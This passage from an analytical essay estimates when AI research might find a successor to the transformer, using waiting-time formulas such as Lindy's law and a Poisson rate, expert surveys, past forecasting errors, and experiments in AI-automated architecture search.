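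The physicist Carlton Caves has shown where this reasoning goes wrong. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, examines the same formula, which the astrophysicist Richard Gott had applied to everything from Broadway plays to the human species. The usual justification is that an observer is equally likely to arrive at any point in a thing's life. Caves accepts that this holds for a random thing of unknown age. But once the observer learns the age, the right prediction depends on how long such things usually last:

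chance of lasting t more years = share that reach age a + t / share that reach age a

Gott's formula gives a forty-year-old a one-in-three chance of reaching 120, but the chance is practically zero once we account for how long people live. Caves also gives a case where the formula was too pessimistic. The Chicago White Sox won baseball's World Series in 2005. In 1996, when they had not won for 79 years, the formula gave them a 10% chance of winning by 2005. If every team had an equal chance each year, the figure would have been 26%.

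Caves concludes that the formula is usable only for things with no identifiable time scale. AI research does have one, though a rough one, because several landmarks have arrived and the gaps between them are known. One of the readers who replied at Astral Codex Ten proposed a Poisson process, in which events happen at random but at a constant average rate:

chance within t years = 1 − e^(−t / average gap)

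The four landmarks from 2010 to 2024 came an average of 4.7 years apart. That rate implies a 47% chance of another within three years, nearly twice Alexander's figure. Including the two years since 2024, which had no new landmark, lowers the chance to 43%.

Most of the difference comes from what counts as a landmark. The table gives the chance of another within three years.

| Most recent landmark of the right size | Alexander's formula | Constant rate |
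|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 60% | 47% (average gap 4.7 years) |
| Transformer, 2017 | 25% | 35% (one gap of 7 years) |
| Deep learning, 2010 | 16% | 7% (one gap of 43 years) |

Both formulas can be treated as versions of a third, for events whose rate is constant but unknown. If n landmarks have arrived in the last T years, the chance of another within t years is

1 − (T / (T + t))^n

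Counting only the transformer makes n 1 and T 9, which gives Alexander's 25%. Counting all four landmarks since 2010 makes n 4 and T 16, which gives 50%. Counting only deep learning and the transformer gives 29%. The relevant estimates are those between 25% and 35%, because chatbots and reasoning models came from added training stages and so aren't method shifts in the sense used here. The higher estimates are more useful to someone who only wants to know when AI will next improve in a surprising way.

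The forecast also depends on whether Lindy's law describes an average or a median. Alexander takes the law to mean that a process continues on average for about as long as it already has, but in his formula that length is the median. The average is infinite, because the formula gives a small chance to extremely long waits. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law*, a 2024 paper about how long signals from alien technology might last, works out what follows if the average remaining life equals the present age. Under that assumption, the same nine-year-old method has a 44% chance of being superseded within three years, instead of 25%.

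One reader also objected that someone using the rule in 2018 would have expected the next paradigm in a year, and someone using it five minutes after GPT-1's release would have expected it in five minutes. Another complained that the predicted date keeps moving later, so that if transformers last another seven years, the rule will then predict sixteen more. Defenders replied that the date should move later when elapsed time is the only information, because a long wait is evidence that such events are rare.

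Alexander's formula can be given a small test on his own list of landmarks. Someone could have used it in eleven of the years from 2011 to 2023, not counting those in which a landmark arrived. It gave at least a 50% chance of a landmark within three years in seven of the eleven, and one arrived in that time in three of those seven cases. It gave lower odds in the other four, and a landmark arrived within three years each time. The formula gave its highest odds just after a landmark, when the next was still some way off. Three gaps are far too few to refute it, and the list is open to dispute. One reader could think of no major advance in 2010 and would have chosen 2015. Moving the start to 2012, when researchers widely accepted deep networks, raises the constant-rate estimate from 47% to 53%.

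A larger problem with all of these formulas is that they estimate the wait for the next landmark, which may not be the one a particular task needs. Chatbots and reasoning models arrived within two years of each other, but neither enabled a program to tell which shots in a film belong together.

### Would a new method pick up where the old one stopped?

Alexander also claims that a stall would last only a few months before progress resumed at the old rate. He grants that five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but says that developers spent most of that time scaling up. A new method could use existing data centres.

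Reasoning models were already on sale when newspapers reported the slowdown of 2024. An Astral Codex Ten reader expects any future stall to look similar, with the delay spread over six to twelve months, because a laboratory can keep improving an old base model by adding training stages.

But a new method needs more than data centres. World models require more first-person video than anyone has yet collected, and a method that doesn't suit GPUs would need new chips. Smaller laboratories cannot afford to compete on scale, so they have every reason to look for a replacement among the existing proposals, but they haven't found one. This is some evidence against a fix within months, although they could have tried the right design and missed its advantage if that advantage appears only at large scale.

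Alexander's essay on sigmoids also contains a counterexample, the air speed record, which stopped rising once nobody wanted to pay for the next kind of engine. Progress in spaceflight stalled for the same reason. According to Carlini, NASA's share of the US federal budget rose from 0.1% in 1958 to roughly 4% within seven years, then fell by half over the next five. Someone who extrapolated from the progress of the 1960s would have expected a base on the Moon.

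A shortage of money could interrupt AI development in the same way. One of Alexander's readers predicts that a stall in scaling would cause a worldwide economic crash and cut investment to a small fraction of its current level. Another replied that investors waited patiently in 2024. But that pause was short, and companies had much less money at stake than they do now. Losing funding when researchers most needed it could delay for years a method that requires very large experiments.

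### What do experts expect?

In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the main American scientific society in the field, published a survey with its *Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*. Of 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with a human's range of abilities.

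The survey question was about current approaches in general, although people often cite the result as three quarters of experts rejecting language models. Two respondents with the same view could give opposite answers if one considered reinforcement learning a current approach and the other considered it a new idea. The respondents also volunteered, and academics have less access to the largest models than company researchers do. Most importantly for a forecast, the question did not cover what would replace current approaches or when.

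Surveys that ask for dates get very different answers to similar questions. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When the question was about fully automating every occupation, the forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second date should not be much later than the first. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast and were influenced by the wording of the question.

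Demis Hassabis's estimate is more useful here because it concerns missing ideas. He gives roughly even odds that one or two big ones remain to be found before AGI. The waiting-time formulas can be added to that. If one idea is missing and has a 25 to 47% chance of arriving within three years, the chance that no missing idea stands in the way by then is

0.5 + 0.5 × (0.25 to 0.47) = 62 to 74%

If two ideas are missing and arrive at the constant rate, the chance that both come within three years is 14%, and the total falls to 57%. These figures assume that the next big idea is the right one, so they are probably too high. Most of each total comes from Hassabis's first 50%, a judgement about whether anything is missing at all. Evidence of a real ceiling would therefore change the totals far more than a better theory of waiting times would.

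According to Transformer, most leading researchers agree that more data and compute will keep improving the best models for now, whatever they think about the long run. The magazine's writer also thinks it increasingly likely that language models will reach some threshold of general intelligence before another method can overtake them.

### How have recent AI forecasts turned out?

Forecasters have mostly underestimated recent AI progress on tests. In 2021 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best scores AI would reach by June 2022. They expected 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition math problems, but the result was 50.3%. They expected 57.1% on the MMLU exam, but the model Chinchilla scored 67.5%.

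In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, people with excellent records in predicting world events gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI specialists gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The specialists' forecast was better, but both groups had considered the event very unlikely.

Some researchers were just as surprised by their own field. Carlini looked back at talks from about 2018 to 2021 and found them "clearly and obviously wrong" in describing language models as toys with no practical use. Carlini still held this view after GPT-3, and thought that predicting the next token could never produce more than a few coherent paragraphs. One reader of Alexander's essay left a doctoral programme in AI in 2016 because deep learning looked like a fad.

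Early predictions of a plateau have also failed. On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes a team at the Wharton business school that fitted curves to data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI can complete. In early 2026 the team forecast that progress would level off, but the next model released was well above its curve. Alexander lists this among several embarrassing cases, including United Nations forecasters who kept expecting falling birth rates to stabilise. He chose these cases because the forecasts were wrong, so they don't show how often such forecasts fail.

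Forecasters have also expected breakthroughs too early. Carlini recalls that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, reportedly said in the 1970s that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. In a 2016 survey of 352 researchers by Grace's team, the accuracy of the forecasts was mixed. The respondents expected AI to write a good high-school essay by 2026, which ChatGPT could do about three years earlier, but their estimate for translation, 2024, was close. They expected AI to write a bestselling book by 2049.

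None of the recent surprises on tests required a new architecture. Google's Minerva scored 50.3% on MATH with an existing language model that was trained on more mathematics, wrote out its steps, and chose the most common of many answers. Forecasters had underestimated how far the current method would go. If anything, their record suggests that goals can arrive early because fewer tasks need a new method than people assume. It is not evidence that new methods themselves arrive sooner than expected.

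Carlini responds with very wide margins of error. In March 2025, Carlini thought language models might exceed human experts at most economically useful mental work within three to five years, but might also improve only in ordinary ways. Such a forecast is hard to prove wrong, which limits its use, but it fairly describes what someone could know at the time. A company that had planned for both outcomes would have coped better than one that had bet on either.

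### Can AI systems find the next method sooner?

All these estimates assume that people do the research. Alexander thinks AI systems will speed it up, so he regards Lindy's law as an upper bound on the wait.

AI should be well suited to finding a better architecture in one respect. Although no program can reliably judge a film, a program can measure a language model's prediction error. An AI system can therefore propose a change, train a small model, check the error and try again without human supervision.

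Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, works in roughly this way on computer programs. Language models suggest changes to a program, an automatic test scores every version, and the best ones become the starting point for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply certain four-by-four tables of numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best known method, from 1969, needed 49. It also sped up one of the calculations used to train Google's Gemini models by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. The first result was new mathematics and the second was useful engineering, but neither changed how Gemini learns.

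*AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (2025) reports that a system of language models searched for new architectures by running 1,773 experiments, using about 20,000 hours of GPU time, and found 106 designs that did better than the human-made ones it started from. The title's comparison to AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, is too generous. All the designs belonged to one known family of efficient alternatives to the transformer's attention, and the system tested them on small models, where differences between designs poorly predict how they will compare at full size.

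Andrej Karpathy ran a simpler experiment in March 2026. An AI agent spent about two days adjusting the program that trains a small language model, trying about 700 changes and keeping about 20. The changes it kept took 11% off the training time needed to reach GPT-2's level, even though Karpathy had already tuned the program by hand. These changes also worked on a model twice as deep. Since the model was still a transformer at the end, this is better evidence that AI can do routine research well than that it can find a new principle.

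An automatic score may steer the search away from a method shift. A system that keeps only changes that lower the error in a short test would have rejected the early diffusion models, which made worse pictures than GANs. A new learning principle can also make the old score unusable. GANs don't assign probabilities to pictures, so nobody could have compared them with earlier models by prediction error. In today's experiments, people have to decide that a different measure matters.

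The cost of large tests limits the gain as well. Suppose that 60% of the time needed to develop a new method goes on ideas and programming, and 40% on full-size training runs. If AI made the first part ten times as fast and left the second unchanged, the whole process would take

0.6 / 10 + 0.4 = 0.46

of the original time. The work would go about twice as fast, not ten times. Doubling the constant rate would raise the chance of another landmark within three years from 47% to 72%, a large change but still far from certainty. If AI systems learned to predict from small tests which designs would work at full size, they could skip many of the expensive runs, and the gain would be much larger.

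Faster research would also help the present method. The same systems that look for a successor can improve the transformer every week, as AlphaEvolve and Karpathy's agent did, and each improvement raises the standard a new design has to beat. Optical lithography outlasted its intended replacements for decades because it kept improving in this way. Automated research could therefore bring full quality sooner and still delay the shift to a new method, or make it unnecessary.
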